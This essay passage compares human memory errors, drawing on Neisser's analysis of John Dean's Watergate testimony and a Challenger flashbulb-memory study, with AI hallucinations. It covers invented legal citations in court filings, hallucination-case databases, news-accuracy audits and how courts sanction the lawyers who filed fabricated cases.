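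Nixon said several times that day that he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered this but swore it happened on 13 March. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it. The transcript for 13 March contains no such remark.

Neisser concluded that many of Dean's memories of single events were based on repeated ones, and he called such memories "repisodic". Nixon brought up the money repeatedly, so Dean remembered that they had discussed it but not when. Dean could therefore be wrong about particular conversations and still be right that there was a cover-up, that Nixon knew about it, and that he was willing to pay to keep it going. Nixon resigned, and his most senior staff went to prison for what Dean said they had done.

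Neisser knew how the trials had ended before he began, and he could check only a small part of the testimony. He also guessed that Dean, who was ambitious and self-centred, reconstructed more than most people would. Even so, Dean was a good witness to whether Nixon knew about the cover-up, but a poor one to what Nixon said on a given afternoon.

Dean's intelligence may have made him more honest, but it did not stop him from misremembering these events. Neisser quotes the writer Mary McCarthy, who thought in 1973 that Dean had resolved to tell the truth about them because he was intelligent enough to see that he should.

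### Hinton's comparison with language models

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, uses Dean to argue that language models make things up in much the same way as people. In a talk summarized on the website Stellar Moments, he argues that an experience changes the strength of connections in the brain, and the person later constructs a plausible story from them, influenced by everything learned since, rather than fetching a stored file. A language model also keeps what it has learned in the strength of its connections and constructs its answers from them. The meetings Dean described did take place, contrary to the summary, but he was mistaken about what people said in them.

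Neisser found that Dean remembered best what he had heard or said repeatedly. According to Kalai and colleagues' theory, a base model is similar in this respect, because it is most reliable on facts that recur in its training text. Both can therefore get the general picture right while inventing details.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. Dean attended the meetings, so Neisser could trace many of his errors to something that did happen on another day, or to something Dean wished had happened. A chatbot that invents a court case has had no such experience. Dean was also right about the general picture, whereas an invented precedent is wrong on the main point, that a court made the decision. As with confabulating patients, similar behaviour need not come from a similar mechanism. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that making things up proves a model has nothing like human memory,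 but it is weak evidence that models and human memory work alike.

### Where students were when they heard about the Challenger

Neisser next studied a larger group over a longer period. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. Psychologists call a vivid memory of hearing such news a flashbulb memory, because it feels like a photograph. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) describes the study Harsch and Neisser carried out at Emory University. The day after the disaster, 106 students wrote down how they had heard about it. About 32 months later, 44 of them answered the same questions again, and about six months after that, Harsch interviewed 40 of the 44.

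The researchers compared each student's later accounts with their first. A student could score two points each for where they were, what they were doing and how they got the news, plus one for minor details such as the time of day. After 32 months, the average score was 2.95 out of 7. Three of the 44 students got full marks, and 15 scored zero or one. Only 11 remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

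By the interviews, average accuracy had fallen to 2.75, but average confidence was 5.28 out of 7. The correlation between the two was 0.29, not statistically significant. With only 40 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.55, so confidence may have been a weak guide to accuracy or no guide at all. Confidence was more closely related to whether students told the same story at the interview as they had six months earlier (0.57), but a witness who repeats the same account can still be wrong.

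Harsch tried several methods of jogging the students' memories and finally showed them their own handwriting. Nobody who had given a wrong account recovered the original memory. One student had written that she heard the news at a travel agency, but she did not remember being there even after reading this. Another suggested that he must have filled in the first form in a hurry.

The day after the disaster, 21% of the students said they had learned of it from television, compared with 45% after 32 months. Neisser and Harsch suggested that some had seen the news on television at some point and misremembered that as the first time they heard it. Dean made a similar error when he placed the conversation about the million dollars on the wrong day.

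A first account written within a day is a good but imperfect record, and nothing depended on the students' answers. In a criminal trial, a great deal can depend on what a witness says. The Innocence Project counted 375 exonerations based on DNA evidence in the United States between 1989 and 2020, and mistaken eyewitness identification had contributed to 69% of the convictions. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which includes cases without DNA evidence, the share is a little over a quarter, and perjury or false accusation is more than twice as common as mistaken identification. The figures differ partly because DNA helps most in crimes such as rape by a stranger, where the main question is who did it. Neither figure measures the share of witnesses who pick the wrong person, because the records leave out correct identifications and wrongful convictions that nobody has discovered.

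### An invented precedent, from ChatGPT to a fine

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim brought in New York against an airline. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases.

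Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations and references to other cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false references.

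In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them mainly for what they did after others raised the problem, which he described as "conscious avoidance" and false and misleading statements to the court. Their false claim that *Varghese* was a real case may have begun as a sincere mistake and become much closer to a lie once they had reason to doubt it. The copies of the opinions that ChatGPT gave them were not evidence that the cases existed, because ChatGPT had also supplied the citations.

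Lawyers were still making this mistake three years later, with much better models. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

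### What the number of court cases can show

The database has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the first two totals below. The third comes from Charlotin's page, and the company Vaquill AI reported the fourth from a later version of that page.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
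|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

(The last column is calculated.)

The total keeps rising, but since May 2026 it has not been rising any faster. According to *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026), the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The database can keep growing steadily even when cases fall, because a decision may be added long after the judge made it, so the counts for the latest quarters may rise over the next year.

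The pattern differs in Canada. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian database contained 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from the first nine months of 2026.

None of these counts is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If people prepared three times as many filings with AI and each was half as likely to contain an invented case, the number of filings with invented cases would still rise by 50%. Better detection could also raise the count, though eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains much of the growth in 2025, since people would then have found more cases from earlier years too. That is a fair point, but judges and opposing lawyers were less likely to check for invented cases in 2023, and few people go back through old filings.

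The counts also leave out many errors. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so fake citations that nobody noticed are missing. Readers send in many of the cases, so the counts are skewed towards countries where people know about the project. Other trackers have different rules. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

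It is hard to learn from these records which people or models make the most errors. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about half of the firms were solo practices and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less carefully or have worse research tools, but they may also file a large share of the documents. Social Science Space reports that most records of incidents up to December 2025 did not identify the model. ChatGPT is the most common in the rest, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. So the database can't show whether more capable models invent fewer cases.

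AI errors in court filings include more than invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Checking only that a case exists would therefore miss at least a quarter of the errors, so someone also has to read the decision.

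### Answers about the news and everyday questions

To estimate an error rate, researchers need a sample of answers that includes the correct ones. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of the answers, so it is not a hallucination rate. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20%. The broadcasters chose the questions, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

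OpenAI has published figures that are closer to ordinary use. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported how often answers to typical ChatGPT requests contained a major factual error when the model could search the web:

| Model | Answers with a major factual error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| o3 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 4.8% |

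The reasoning model o3 was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming, but it made about as many factual errors. GPT-5, a later model, made far fewer. As on the benchmarks, greater capability only sometimes came with fewer errors. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and it used another model to find the errors. That model may have missed some that an expert would notice.

### What happens after a false statement

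Courts can often check a witness's memory of a hat only against other people's memories, so they rely on cross-examination. Dean's testimony shows how badly cross-examination can work on a sincere witness. An invented case is much easier to expose, since anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. A model's errors are therefore unusually easy to catch in court filings, and similar errors in a private letter or a school essay may go unnoticed.

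Search tools help people check for hallucinations and help models avoid them, but they don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better.

Penalties fall on the people who use the model. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) summarises court-data analyst Adam Feldman's review of 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or made further errors after someone had alerted them, and less common when they admitted the mistake promptly. Lawyers who are careless or dishonest at the start may also respond badly when the error is found, so an admission may not account for the whole difference.

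Individual cases fit Feldman's findings. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after he knew about the problem. He pointed out that 90% of his citations were accurate, and the court fined him $5,000 for the invented ones. By contrast, a lawyer in *Mercante v. Tarzia* withdrew the one invented case he had cited when confronted. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge ruled that he had broken the rules but imposed no penalty. In Canada, where 83% of the cases involve people without a lawyer, only 23% have led to severe sanctions.

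A fine gives a lawyer a reason to check next time, but it doesn't change the model. Developers have less reason to reduce errors if only their users bear the consequences. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a proposal to hold a company responsible for its AI summaries as if it had hired people to write them. This would encourage companies to have their systems abstain more often, though they might also withhold useful answers that could be wrong.

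Publishers already bear some of this responsibility. Willison also quotes a correction in *The New York Times*, which had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was actually an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation.
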